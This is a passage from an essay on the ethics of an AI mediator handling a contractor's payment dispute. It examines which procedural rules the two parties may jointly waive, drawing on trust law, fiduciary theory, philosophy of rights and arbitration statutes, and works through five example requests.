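| Partly people outside the dispute | Those people, if they find out | Those people, for their part |

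### The procedure itself, or each party

If a procedure is literally the mediator's principal, then the mediator owes its duty to the procedure. This would explain why the mediator should refuse on Saturday, since Ana and Ben cannot waive a duty that is not owed to them.

A procedure isn't harmed when a mediator breaks it, and it can't demand compliance, accept an apology or excuse a lapse. People can owe duties to corporations, which also lack feelings, but a corporation has property that a breach can damage and directors who can complain or settle on its behalf. The marketplace could give its procedure a spokesperson too, such as an ethics officer with authority to grant exceptions, but then the mediator would owe its duty to whoever the officer represents rather than to the procedure. Loyalty to a procedure describes how the mediator ranks its instructions, but doesn't identify anyone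 the mediator wrongs by breaking the rules.

A more natural reading is that the mediator owes Ana and Ben each a mediation run by the rules. The procedure is then what the mediator owes, as a caterer may owe a customer a meal cooked to an agreed recipe. If the mediator accidentally reveals Ana's $7,000 limit, Ana is the one with a complaint, and she can decide whether to forgive the marketplace. This reading also explains why Ben can't shorten her three days, however good his reasons.

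It gives the mediator no ground for refusing once Ana and Ben agree, because both have then waived their claims and no duty remains. There is a close parallel in the law of trusts, where a trustee holds property for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. *Enforcing charitable trusts* (Jing, 2021) states the rule from the 1841 English case *Saunders v Vautier* that beneficiaries who are all adults under no disability can together require the trustee to hand over the property and so end the trust. The trustee has to comply even if he or she thinks them foolish.

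One possible answer is that some rights cannot be waived, though philosophers disagree about whether such rights can exist. On the will theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the function of a right is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, so a right its holder cannot waive is a contradiction. On the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, and some rights may serve them better if she can't give them up. The usual example is the right not to be enslaved. Ana needs money for wages on Monday, and a protection against pressure does little for her if she can sign it away under pressure. Still, being told to take a deal is far less serious than slavery, and Ben, who is in no hurry, could fairly object that the mediator is treating him like a child.

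A waiver also removes only the mediator's duty not to urge Ana and Ben. It doesn't create a duty to urge them, just as telling a neighbour he may borrow a ladder doesn't oblige him to borrow it. The marketplace can therefore decline to offer that kind of mediation, unless it has promised to do whatever the parties jointly ask. This defends a mediator that refuses, but only by showing that refusal is permissible. The proposal ranks the rules above the parties' wishes, so it seems to need a reason why agreeing would be wrong.

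### Trusts for purposes

For centuries, courts have dealt with people who wanted a trustee to serve a cause instead of a person. Ann Cracherode, who died in 1802, left the Bishop of Durham about £30,000 in trust for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved. Her cousins sued, and in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) Sir William Grant held that the trust failed. Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, so the money went to her next of kin. Grant said, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Without such a person, a court could not control how the bishop spent the money, and he would in effect own it.

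Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle, and it closely resembles the objection to owing a duty to a procedure. Charitable trusts are the main exception. They need no named beneficiary, because the Attorney General can enforce them for the public. Since 1853, English law has also let "any person interested" in a charitable trust bring a case against its trustees. Parliament never defined the phrase, and Jing finds that the courts interpret it mainly to help ensure that the trust is properly carried out. English law also counts advancing conflict resolution as a charitable purpose if it benefits the public, though a marketplace's mediation service for its own customers would be unlikely to qualify.

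Some jurisdictions also allow trusts for purposes that are not charitable. *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (Brown and Iwobi, 2025) traces the model to a 1997 Cayman Islands law, under which an enforcer takes the place of the missing beneficiary. Scotland's *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* provides for a similar supervisor, who oversees the trustees and cannot be one of them. If the trustees break the trust, the supervisor has the same remedies as a beneficiary. Unlike the Cayman enforcer, the supervisor is optional, because the Act also lets anyone with an interest in the purpose ask a court to order the trustees to fulfil it. In Canada, *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (Gillen, 2016) would let the founder of any express trust suggest enforcers, even if the trust already has beneficiaries who can enforce it.

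These laws no longer require a beneficiary, but they keep Grant's requirement that somebody be able to go to court. Alexandra Braun, a critic of the Scottish scheme, warns that it could create property that nobody owns and no creditor can reach. Loyalty to a procedure carries a similar danger, because if the mediator owes nothing to Ana, Ben or anyone else, the marketplace has put it beyond the reach of any complaint.

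Appointing an enforcer may not solve the problem. Low (2018), in *Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts*, argues that the beneficiary principle concerns the right to overlook a breach as well as the right to enforce. A beneficiary can decide that a lapse isn't worth a lawsuit. An enforcer isn't free to do that, so he has a duty to enforce, and again he owes it to no one. Low concludes that such duties are untenable in private law. Charities avoid this problem because their enforcer's duty belongs to public law.

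Suppose the marketplace appoints a retired judge to enforce Ana and Ben's procedure. If she may excuse any breach, Ana and Ben need only persuade her to excuse theirs. If she may not, someone must hold her to her duty, someone else must hold that person to theirs, and so on until the chain reaches a public body or a person with a stake of their own. Low's argument is a serious objection to a purely private arrangement. But Low considers it a defect that nobody is free to forgo enforcement, and the mediator needs that feature if it is to refuse on Saturday. Morality, unlike private law, also has familiar duties without a right-holder, such as the duty to give to charity.

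Courts sometimes look past a stated purpose to the people it benefits. In 1896, an English court considered a gift of £5,000 to plant trees for shelter on an estate, far more than the trees would cost. It held that the gift was for the estate's owners, who could spend the surplus as they chose. If the rule against urging likewise benefits only Ana and Ben, calling it a purpose will not stop them from setting it aside.

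### Loyalty to a purpose

Miller and Gold (2015), in *Fiduciary Governance*, make the fullest case that loyalty need not be owed to a person. A fiduciary holds discretionary power that she must use for others and not for herself. Most theories assume that she serves a particular beneficiary, as a lawyer serves a client. Miller and Gold call this a service mandate and distinguish it from a governance mandate, under which a fiduciary pursues an abstract purpose. Their clearest example is the trustees of a charity. The people who benefit change over time, but the mandate lasts as long as its purpose does. For example, a nineteenth-century trust to care for horses retired from pulling fire wagons could continue after any particular horse died, but not after horses were no longer used for that work.

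Governance mandates carry what Miller and Gold call standalone duties. These are mandatory and enforceable, but the fiduciary owes them to no particular person. Loyalty requires her to use her discretion only to advance the mandate's purpose. She must avoid personal interests that could interfere with that purpose and other mandates that would. She must also deal fairly, which rules out quietly neglecting one of several purposes to favour another.

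Miller and Gold's discussion of judges comes closest to mediation. Some scholars regard judges as fiduciaries, but it's hard to say for whom. If the litigants are the beneficiaries, a judge has to be loyal to two opponents at once, which fits badly with her neutrality. If the beneficiaries are "the people", it is unclear whether that means the people of the district, the whole nation or future generations as well. Miller and Gold suggest that a judge may instead have a mandate to serve purposes such as legality and justice. A mediator faces the same problem of loyalty to two opponents, and it could also have a mandate of this kind.

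The solution fits a mediation programme better than a single case. Governance mandates concern purposes that cannot be reduced to the interests of particular individuals, but Ana and Ben's dispute is between two particular people. Miller and Gold also concede that the usual standard of fairness, which forbids favouring one beneficiary over another, doesn't carry over well to purposes, and fairness between two people is most of a mediator's job. The marketplace's programme outlasts any one dispute and has a purpose beyond the interests of any two disputants. A provider can owe duties to both the disputants and that purpose. Miller and Gold cite the legal scholar James Penner's observation that trustees often owe loyalty to beneficiaries and allegiance to the founder's purposes at the same time.

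Who chooses the purpose also matters. On Miller and Gold's account, the fiduciary's power comes from whoever established the mandate, which here is the marketplace. If the marketplace is allowed to define the purpose as closing disputes cheaply, a mediator loyal to that purpose is loyal to the marketplace.

The marketplace also cannot simply borrow a purpose from the profession, because mediators disagree about what mediation is for. Wolski (2017), in *An Ethical Evaluation Process for Mediators*, lists objectives that include satisfying individual needs, improving relationships, fair and stable outcomes, and efficiency, and points out that they can conflict. Courts emphasise speed and settlement. Wolski also describes Laurence Boulle's four models of mediation. Settlement mediators move the parties towards a compromise, facilitative mediators help them negotiate over their interests, therapeutic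 mediators work on the relationship, and evaluative mediators predict what a court would do and may try to get the parties to accept a particular settlement.

On Saturday, a mediator whose purpose was settlement would start pushing, while one whose purpose was to shield people from pressure would refuse. Wolski finds wide agreement only that self-determination is central, and that purpose most favours granting the request. Ana and Ben chose the process jointly, so a mediator that refused would override their choice in order to protect their freedom to choose. Whether a duty to serve a purpose survives the parties' waiver therefore depends on which purpose the provider wrote down.

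### People outside the dispute

In a variant of the case, Ben plans to sell the house and will let Ana have the full $10,000 if she signs a false statement that her rewiring passed inspection. They ask the mediator to waive its honesty rule and draft the statement. Ana and Ben can't waive the buyer's claim not to be deceived about the wiring, whatever they can waive between themselves. The mediator should refuse, as should anyone else they ask, because the duty not to deceive the buyer doesn't depend on being a mediator.

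Few outsiders have a claim as strong as that. Ana's workers would like her to be paid before Monday, but a strong interest in an outcome does not give them a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person whose spouse holds a winning lottery ticket. That person has a strong interest in the payment but no right of their own that the lottery pay the spouse. The encyclopedia also reports Nicolas Cornell's argument that people can be wronged even when nobody owed them a duty, as when someone overhears a lie meant for another person and is harmed by acting on it. If he is right, the false statement about the wiring would also wrong a lodger who happened to read it and trusted the sockets. Other philosophers dispute his view.

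Later users of the marketplace are outsiders too. A homeowner who signs up next month may confide in the mediator because the published rules state that it never urges anyone to settle. If the marketplace makes exceptions without disclosing them, it misleads her. The *Model Standards* list promoting public confidence in mediation as one of their three primary goals.

Disclosure would solve most of this problem. If the marketplace published a rule that the mediator will urge a settlement when both parties ask it to, nobody who read the rules could complain of being misled. The marketplace mainly owes later users a procedure that matches its description. That is a reason to refuse Ana and Ben's request under the present rules, but it doesn't explain why the rules should have been written that way.

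### When a procedure matters apart from its results

If the rules were only a means to good settlements, the mediator could drop them whenever it saw a quicker way to the same settlement. Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice, which Stulberg uses to defend neutrality about outcomes, help show when dropping the rules would be a mistake.

A perfect procedure, such as letting one child cut the cake and the other choose, has no authority of its own. The children would lose nothing if a parent used a kitchen scale to divide the cake exactly. The rules of an imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, carry more weight. They bind even a judge who feels sure of the answer and thinks she could reach it faster without the rules of evidence, because people who feel sure are often wrong and no one has a better way to check the verdict than a careful trial.

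Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. If several people freely make a series of fair bets, any resulting division of the money is fair. He adds that the bets must actually take place. Almost any division could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility is no reason to consider a division fair.

This condition limits how an AI mediator may use its predictions. Suppose it has handled thousands of disputes and predicts, with good reason, that Ana and Ben would settle at $7,800 if they bargained until Monday. It could save them the weekend by announcing $7,800 as the result. But if their settlement is a matter of pure procedural justice, that figure would be fair only if Ana and Ben agreed to it. The mediator may propose the figure if its other rules allow, but it cannot substitute its prediction for their bargaining.

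Their dispute is only partly of that kind, despite Stulberg's view of mediation. Whether the tiling is defective and what it costs to repair are matters of fact, and an arbitrator would probably award Ana about $9,000. By that standard, mediation is an imperfect procedure, which is why a $3,000 settlement still looks unfair even when everyone has followed the rules. But there is no right answer to how much money Ana would give up to be paid by Monday, or whether Ben would prefer a repair to a refund, until they choose.

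This explains why the mediator may not skip steps on its own initiative, however good its forecasts are. It doesn't show that the mediator should refuse on Saturday when Ana and Ben ask it to push them. By asking, they are choosing a different procedure, and if they choose freely and the new procedure is fair, the resulting settlement can be as fair as any other. Any reason to keep the original rules has to come from whatever made those rules binding.

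### Consent

The simplest ground for obligations here is that everyone agreed to the procedure. The marketplace told Ana and Ben how the mediator would behave, they accepted, and each is entitled to rely on the mediator behaving that way.

How far the parties' acceptance of the rules can ground obligations depends on how they came to accept them. Ana may have clicked through the marketplace's terms two years before she had heard of Ben, when the alternative was to find work elsewhere. Her consent is better evidence that she knew the rules than that she would have chosen them. A mediator's duties depend instead on the marketplace's consent, which is much firmer because the marketplace wrote the rules and invited people to trust them.

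But consent does not provide a reason to refuse on Saturday. People who have received a promise can release the one who made it, and both disputants have done so. Their agreement on Monday has no obvious priority over their agreement on Saturday, since the same two people made both.

The marketplace could reply that changing the rules requires its consent too, because it was a party to the original agreement. That may well be right in contract law, but it would make the marketplace the only party able to enforce the mediator's rules or waive them. When it wanted a case closed, it would readily let the mediator push the disputants to settle.

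### Fair play

In his 1955 article *Are There Any Natural Rights?*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an obligation that does not depend on a promise. When people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Hart held that this obligation is a directed duty, owed to the other participants. Rawls later developed the idea as fair play, adding that the scheme must be just and that the obligated person must have accepted its benefits.

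Robert Nozick's objection, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is that people could create obligations for you by giving you things you never asked for. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and each spend a day broadcasting music, news and funny stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick thinks you plainly don't have to give up your day.

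Rawls's requirement that people accept the benefits partly answers this objection. The listener at the window merely received the broadcasts. Ana's position is between his and that of someone who signed up, because she used the mediator and confided in it, but the marketplace had made it the only free way to get at her money. The marketplace's own position is clear. It chose to run the scheme, and it profits when disputants are patient and candid because they expect the rules to hold. Fair play therefore gives disputants a strong claim that the marketplace keep to the rules in return.

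Whether that claim still holds after a joint request depends on who bears the burden of the rule. The three-day rule makes Ana and Ben wait, and they are also the ones who benefit. If both want to stop, they aren't exploiting a sacrifice made by anyone else. The same is true of the rule against urging.

The ban on discussing either party's limit is different. Suppose Ana and Ben ask the mediator to check their final figures and tell each of them whether the other is bluffing. If it does this for every pair that asks, a contractor in another case who declines to join such a request will look as though she has something to hide, whereas before her silence revealed nothing. Ana and Ben had that same protection all week because other users went without confirmation even when they were telling the truth. Fair play therefore gives the mediator a reason to refuse them. Nozick's objection has less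 force here, because Ana and Ben each used the protection when asked how far they would go, rather than merely receiving it.

A single exception would make no noticeable difference to anyone. With software, though, the provider is always deciding about a policy.

### Role

A boxing referee must stop a fight when one boxer can no longer defend himself, even if both want to carry on, because stopping the fight is part of the referee's role. Michael Hardimon's 1994 article *Role Obligations* describes such duties as moral requirements that attach to an institutional role and take their content from its function. Someone who signs up for a role accepts its duties as a package, without negotiating each one. Hardimon thinks a role binds the people who fill it only if they can judge, on reflection, that it is worth having, so the role of torturer creates no such obligations.

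Unlike consent, this ground can still hold when both parties ask the mediator to depart from the procedure. A company that offers mediation takes on a role that existed before its customers arrived, and they can't change that role by agreeing with each other. If Ana and Ben ask the mediator to declare a binding result, it has to tell them that this is no longer mediation, and if they ask it to secretly favour whichever of them pays more, it has to refuse.

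Their actual request is harder, because Boulle's evaluative mediators do try to influence the parties. Urging Ana to accept $7,500 is a disputed style of mediation, but many human mediators would still recognise it as mediation. The role's core duties include being impartial and leaving the decision to the parties, but not following the marketplace's rule against such urging. The marketplace could try to define a narrower role that includes this rule, and give people reasons to value it. Until others recognise that role, its duties rest on the marketplace's promise, and Ana and Ben can release the marketplace from that promise.

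### Hearing the other side

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people will never agree on what a good life or a just society is, and that philosophers should stop expecting them to. In *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), he argued that people nevertheless share a way of handling the disagreement. Councils, courts and parliaments everywhere hear claims and counterclaims before they decide, and a person does much the same when thinking through a hard choice. He therefore took one principle of justice to be universal, the old legal maxim "hear the other side", though the institutions that put it into practice vary with local history.

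One objection to Hampshire's principle is that many societies have refused to hear women, slaves or heretics. A defender can reply that those societies recognised the principle and were wrong about who counted as a side, but this makes the principle less universal than it first appears, because the worst injustices were often decisions about whom to hear. The principle also supports some of the eight rules far better than others. The summary, questions and reasons rules are fairly direct ways of hearing each side, but the principle gives no reason to choose three days over two.

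A right to a hearing does not oblige anyone to keep talking. If Ana and Ben have each had their say and want the questions to stop, the mediator wrongs neither of them by stopping. They could even toss a coin for the last $1,000 without violating the principle, because once they agree on how to decide, there is no other side to hear on that question.

Hampshire's principle does bind the mediator when the other side is somebody who isn't there. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ana's subcontractor was at fault for the tiling, and want the mediator to draft a finding to that effect so that Ana can refuse to pay him. Their agreement is no reason to blame him without asking him what happened. The principle requires the mediator to refuse however firmly they insist, and this requirement doesn't rely on a promise, on benefits anyone has received or on a settled view of the mediator's role.

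So once both parties want to set the procedure aside, the grounds support some parts of it more strongly than others. They give the mediator strong reason to keep to the core of its role and to rules that protect absent people or that other users rely on. The rule against urging has little support beyond the marketplace's freedom to decline and its published commitment to later users. A sponsor that wants this rule to withstand a joint request has to show what the parties or others gain from it.

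### Who owes the duty when the mediator is software

The marketplace can build a mediator that refuses joint requests, but the refusal is just how the software behaves, and any obligation belongs to the marketplace. Similarly, a time lock on a bank vault stays shut until nine in the morning even if the manager asks to open it, but the lock has no obligation to anyone. The bank chose the lock and is responsible to its customers for what happens if it fails.

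When the mediator is software, each ground places the obligation on the marketplace, which made the promise, profits from the users' restraint, and took on the role by offering the service. If the marketplace hires a mediation company that runs cases under its own name, that company has also made promises to Ana and Ben. The developer of the underlying model usually hasn't promised them anything. It has a contract with the marketplace, and it owes Ana and Ben roughly what any manufacturer owes the people who use its products, such as not advertising that the model keeps secrets when the developer knows it doesn't.

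The mediator's behaviour does not show whether an obligation exists. The mediator may keep refusing to urge Ana to settle after she and Ben have waived the rule, because nobody built a way to switch it off. Conversely, if the marketplace installs a newer model on Sunday that starts pushing people towards settlements, Ana still has the same claim against the marketplace as she had on Saturday. A builder who reports that the system "is committed to" a rule is therefore describing, at most, how reliably the system complies.

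The rules on loyalty also apply to the company. Miller and Gold say a fiduciary should avoid personal interests that could undermine the purpose she serves. The marketplace, unlike the software, stands to earn commission from Ana's next forty jobs. Instructing the mediator to be impartial does nothing about this conflict of interest.

If the mediator leaks Ana's limit to Ben, it can produce a well-worded apology within seconds. But according to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, an apology and redress are due to the person to whom the duty was owed, and they are valuable because they recognise her as wronged. That recognition has to come from the marketplace, which would have to tell Ana in its own name what went wrong and make good her loss, perhaps by paying for the arbitration she can't avoid now that Ben knows her limit.

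Some future system might be able to owe duties itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that someone with a claim has the authority to complain, resist and perhaps exact compensation. A language model can already answer a complaint and change what it does next. But it has no money to compensate Ana, and the marketplace can delete it or rewrite its instructions before it makes amends. Even if such a system had obligations of its own, the marketplace would still have its obligations, just as an employee's duty to be honest with customers doesn't relieve her employer of the same duty.

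## When both parties want to depart from the procedure

A joint departure is a request by both parties that the mediator stop following a rule of the procedure. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which are waivable (the parties may set them aside by agreement) and which are mandatory (they bind the mediator even if every party agrees to drop them). Human mediators and arbitrators have long dealt with such requests, and arbitration law is much firmer about them than mediators' own standards.

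### What mediators' standards let the parties waive

The 2005 *Model Standards* of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution give no guidance on how a mediator should balance the parties' say over the process against her duty to conduct a good one. The tension dates from the 2005 revision. Meyerson explains in *ABA, AAA, and ACR Adopt Revised Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* that the 1994 version applied self-determination only to the outcome.

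The standards are more definite about conflicts of interest. If a mediator used to do business with Ben, she has to disclose it, and she may continue if both parties then agree. But if the conflict "might reasonably be viewed as undermining the integrity of the mediation", she must withdraw even if both parties trust her completely and want her to stay, because the test is how the conflict would look to a reasonable outsider. They also can't waive her duty to withdraw if she can't be impartial.

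The parties have more freedom over confidentiality and may make their own rules about it. According to Meyerson's summary of the notes published with the standards, the mediator may still decide not to disclose something after the parties have agreed that she can.

In 2022, the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) and the American Bar Association's family law section set up a task force to update the separate standards for family cases. The result, AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), sets stricter conditions for waiving a conflict of interest. The parties must sign an informed, written waiver, and the mediator may continue only if she believes she can remain impartial. If her impartiality is compromised, she "shall" withdraw regardless of what the parties have agreed.

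If a conflict might reasonably be viewed as undermining the mediation, the family standards say that a mediator "should" withdraw, where the 2005 standards say "shall". A family mediator with a very strong reason could therefore stay on in a case that a mediator under the 2005 standards would have to leave. The drafters may not have meant to relax the rule, because an earlier clause requires a family mediator to withdraw if a conflict "might undermine" the integrity of the mediation, and the two tests are hard to tell apart. The stricter reading is safer for an AI mediator, because a box that Ben ticks at the start does little to make the marketplace's interest in Ana's commission look harmless.

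The family standards also list more reasons to stop. The mediator must suspend or end the process if she reasonably believes that a party can't take part safely and effectively. Other grounds include a party using the mediation for illegal or otherwise inappropriate conduct, a party withholding information that the other needs to make an informed decision, and an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes is unconscionable or unsafe. The 2005 standards let a mediator stop over criminal conduct, domestic abuse or behaviour that jeopardises the process, but not just because the bargain is a bad one.

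The American Bar Association (ABA)'s House of Delegates, which decides the association's policy, was due to consider the family standards in February 2026. The association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) doesn't list them among the actions, and the only resolution there that the dispute resolution section submitted by itself concerned ombuds offices. The councils of two ABA sections have endorsed the standards, but that doesn't make them ABA policy. The House had another meeting scheduled for the summer, so a sponsor should check whether it approved them there before describing them as ABA policy. Neither set of standards has the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts it.

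### How arbitration law handles the same clash

England's *Arbitration Act 1996* starts from the principle that parties should be free to agree how to resolve their disputes, "subject only to such safeguards as are necessary in the public interest". They can settle most procedural questions between themselves, including how many arbitrators to have and whether to hold an oral hearing. A schedule to the Act lists the provisions they can't contract out of.

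One of these mandatory provisions, section 33, requires the tribunal to act fairly and impartially, to give each party a reasonable opportunity to put his case and answer his opponent's, and to choose procedures that avoid unnecessary delay and expense. The provision that lets a court remove an arbitrator is also mandatory, so the parties can't avoid section 33 by agreeing to give up that remedy.

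The Departmental Advisory Committee, which prepared the Act, explained in its 1996 report why section 33 had to be mandatory (quoted in i-law's *London Maritime Arbitration*). The committee did not see how a proceeding without these duties could properly be called an arbitration. It also thought that the public interest was at stake, and that parties therefore "cannot effectively agree" to let arbitrators be unfair or partial, or deny somebody a reasonable chance to put his case.

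Despite the committee's remark about the name, two people could still hold an unfair proceeding and call it something else. The committee's appeal to the public interest is more persuasive, because courts enforce arbitration awards. By the time a court does so, the loser may regret agreeing to the procedure, and the state would be taking her money because of that agreement. The committee said the same about procedures that are needlessly slow or expensive. That is harder to accept, because if two shipping companies both want a lavish hearing and pay for it themselves, it isn't obvious whom the law is protecting.

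Section 33 still leaves the parties considerable freedom. In an arbitration, Ana could agree to do without an oral hearing or decide not to answer Ben's last letter, because the arbitrator must give her an opportunity to put her case but she need not use it. However, she could not agree to let the arbitrator refuse to listen if she wants to speak.

Many other countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law published in 1985 by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. Article 18 requires the tribunal to treat the parties equally and give each a "full opportunity" to present its case. Article 19 lets the parties agree on the procedure, subject to the rest of the law, and Article 18 has no exception for parties who agree otherwise. Article 34 protects a tribunal that refuses an unfair request. A court may normally set aside an award if the tribunal ignored the parties'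 agreed procedure, but not if their agreement conflicted with a provision they could not exclude. The South African Law Commission (2001) described a similar arrangement, in which the parties may modify the tribunal's powers, subject to its duty to be fair.

Parties who dislike these limits can settle their dispute or together dismiss the arbitrator. They can't keep him, release him from his duty to be fair, and still expect a court to enforce the award.

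Mediation needs fewer mandatory rules than this. Ana can refuse any settlement, so a poor hearing doesn't bind her to anything, and if she and Ben choose a rough, hasty process, they mostly risk wasting their own time. But this makes her power to refuse her main protection, and she loses it if she agrees because she has misunderstood the terms or because somebody has frightened or exhausted her. So a mediator most needs to keep the rules that protect free and informed agreement, even when both parties ask to waive them.

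### A decision order for an AI mediator

An AI mediator can apply these ideas by asking four questions about a joint request. The table lists the source of each question and what the mediator does if the request fails it.

| Question | Basis | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Has each party agreed freely, knowing what she is giving up? | The definition of self-determination in the *Model Standards* | Keeps the rule for now, explains it and asks again later |
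| Does the rule protect only the people who have agreed? | The need for consent from whoever disclosed something in private | Keeps whatever protects somebody else and changes the rest |
| Would the process still be mediation? | The ban on conducting another procedure under the name of mediation | Proposes the other process and explains how it differs |
| Would people outside the dispute be safe from harm? | The grounds for stopping over criminal conduct and unsafe agreements | Refuses, and withdraws openly if the parties insist |

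If the answer to all four is yes, the mediator complies. It gives a warning first if a party could lose something she can't get back.

Consent comes first because one party's request and the other's silence don't amount to a joint request. Harm to outsiders comes last because it often depends on the exact terms, which the parties may have changed by then. If it is already clear that a request would endanger somebody, the mediator doesn't need to consider the other questions.

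The mediator should check consent in private, since Ana is unlikely to say in front of Ben that he has been threatening her with bad reviews. AFCC's standards have family mediators meet each party separately and confidentially to explore barriers such as language, literacy and financial pressure. An AI mediator could similarly ask Ana and Ben the same three questions: what the rule does for them, what they expect to happen without it, and who suggested dropping it. A party who can answer in her own words probably understands the request, but one who just types "yes" may not.

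It matters who suggested the departure, because the marketplace may have done so itself. Suppose the marketplace puts a large button marked "Skip the wait" under every offer, and 85% of users press it. Each pair has technically asked for a departure, but the marketplace has in effect repealed its own rule. The marketplace should therefore leave it to the parties to propose departures, and record how often they do.

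Whom a rule protects is a different question from who would be harmed by dropping it, and a request can pass one test and fail the other. The confidences rule protects Ana and Ben, so each may release their own secrets. But if Ana told the mediator that her subcontractor is being treated for alcoholism, releasing everything she said would hurt him. Conversely, if one pair asks the mediator to verify their limits, doing so may not noticeably harm anyone, even though the rule they want to drop also protects other users of the marketplace.

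The same questions show which parts of Ana and Ben's eight rules are waivable.

| Rule | What the parties may waive | What stays mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Confirming a written summary before a proposal | Each party's right to correct a mistake about her case |
| Questions | Each party, any questions put to her | Asking questions of a party who still wants them |
| Reasons | Receiving the reasons for a proposal | Recording them, because testers need them to protect later users |
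| Merits | Hearing the mediator's view at the same time | Giving both parties the same view |
| Confidences | Each party, secrecy about what she said herself | Secrecy about what the other party or an outsider has not released |
| Honesty | Nothing | The whole rule |
| Time | Each party, her own three days | The other party's three days, unless he waives them too |
| Respect | A formal tone | Not belittling either party |

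The marketplace should publish a list like this before anyone has a dispute, as the Arbitration Act does in its schedule. If a party first learns that a rule is mandatory when she asks to drop it, she will reasonably suspect that the mediator made it up.

The table omits the ban on urging anyone to accept, which is part of the time rule, because it is hard to classify. AFCC's standards forbid family mediators to pressure parties into settling, with no exception for parties who ask for it. Outside family cases, a push that both parties want and either can stop at any time would pass all four questions, so this test would let them waive the ban. A marketplace that has told users its mediator never urges anyone to accept would have to change that statement before allowing the waiver. It might make the ban mandatory anyway if disputants do better with a mediator they can't release from it.

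### Five requests from Ana and Ben

Suppose the marketplace's procedure begins with an opening statement from each party in the joint conversation. Ben says they have both read each other's messages and would like to skip this step, and Ana agrees. The mediator can allow this because the statements are for their benefit, the process remains mediation, and nobody else is affected. It first takes a minute to ask each of them privately whether they were hoping to say anything to the other, and if neither was, it skips the statements. This check matters more for Ana, who has written so little that her opening statement may be her best chance to tell Ben directly why she thinks she finished the job. She loses less by skipping it than she would at a trial, because the rules on questions and reasons still apply and she can change her mind later.

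On Saturday afternoon, the two parties are tired of bargaining and ask the mediator to decide the case. The mediator asks whether they want a binding decision or only a figure to react to. If a figure is enough, it can tell both of them what an arbitrator would probably award and make a proposal. If they want a binding decision, they are asking for arbitration, and the mediator should propose that process instead of becoming the arbitrator itself.

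Human mediators have more latitude here. The *Model Standards* let a mediator take on another role in the same dispute if she explains the implications and the parties consent, and some people mediate first and then arbitrate. But a mediator who becomes the arbitrator has already heard things in private. In this case, the AI mediator has information that Ana would take $7,000, and a decision that drew on it would punish her for confiding. Ben may also have said things about her work that she has never had the chance to answer, and in an arbitration section 33 would entitle her to that chance. Two people might accept those risks to avoid paying a second professional to learn the case. With software that saving almost disappears, because the marketplace can give the joint conversation and photographs to a fresh copy of a model, or to a human arbitrator, and leave out the private sessions. A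 fresh copy wouldn't have access to Ana's limit, though it might tend to judge disputes the same way the mediator does.

Ben then suggests that they let each other read their private sessions. Each may release only their own statements, so the mediator needs to get consent from both separately. Ana may not remember everything she told the mediator, so before she agrees, it should show her the passages, including what she said about Monday's wages, and warn her that Ben can't unread them. The mediator can't tell her whether the exchange is a good one, because a remark such as "you have more to lose than Ben" would reveal something about what Ben confided.

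Refusing could also hurt her, since Ben would take it as a sign that she has something to hide. The mediator can reduce this problem by letting each of them choose which passages to release, posting both selections at the same time, and not showing how much either has left out. It tells both of them beforehand that the selections may be incomplete. It removes anything private about outsiders, such as the subcontractor's treatment. It also removes any statement of either party's limit, which the honesty rule forbids it to pass on, though Ana can still tell Ben her limit herself. With these changes, the mediator complies after a warning.

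The fourth request concerns the wiring behind the new tiles. Ana admits that it is unsafe, and Ben, who is about to sell the house, would rather not pay to open the wall. He offers her the full $10,000 if they both sign a promise never to mention the wiring to anyone, including a buyer. Both give informed consent, and confidentiality clauses are ordinary in settlements. But the buyer, who will live with the wiring, has not agreed to anything. The mediator should refuse to draft the clause and explain why. It can offer terms that meet much the same needs, for example that Ana repairs the wiring, an inspector checks it, and the two keep the settlement amount confidential.

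If they insist, the mediator withdraws. That doesn't make the buyer any safer, since Ana and Ben can easily write the clause themselves. The *Model Standards* require the mediator to keep what it has learned confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. AFCC's standards mention threats of harm as a possible exception that a family mediator should explain at the outset. The marketplace could adopt a similar exception for serious physical danger and let the staff member responsible for the case decide whether to warn someone. This would probably make some parties less candid about defects, so the mediator would miss chances to suggest repairs. Even so, the exception seems justified for a risk of electrocution, though not for a badly fitted cupboard. The parties need to know about it before their first private session.

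Finally, suppose either party may cancel a settlement within 24 hours of accepting it, and the marketplace pays out only after this cooling-off period. Late on Sunday, after six hours of offers, Ana accepts $3,000. Ben asks to drop the cooling-off period, and she writes, "Fine. Whatever gets this finished."

Under AFCC's standards, a mediator should offer the parties time to reflect before they sign. They can decline the offer, so a cooling-off period is ordinarily waivable. Here, though, Ana's consent is in doubt. The period exists for people who accept a deal when they are too tired to think about it, and it would be useless if they could waive it in the same state. The mediator should ask Ana privately why she wants to finish tonight. It shouldn't try to infer exhaustion from her writing, because she has been terse from the beginning.

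She answers that she has wages to pay in the morning. Ben didn't cause this pressure, and nearly everyone who settles a dispute needs or fears something. If financial need alone invalidated consent, only people with savings could waive a rule. But the mediator can look for a way to meet her need while keeping the rule in place. With her consent, it suggests to both parties that the marketplace release the undisputed $3,000 now, while the question of whether this is her final payment stays open for 24 hours.

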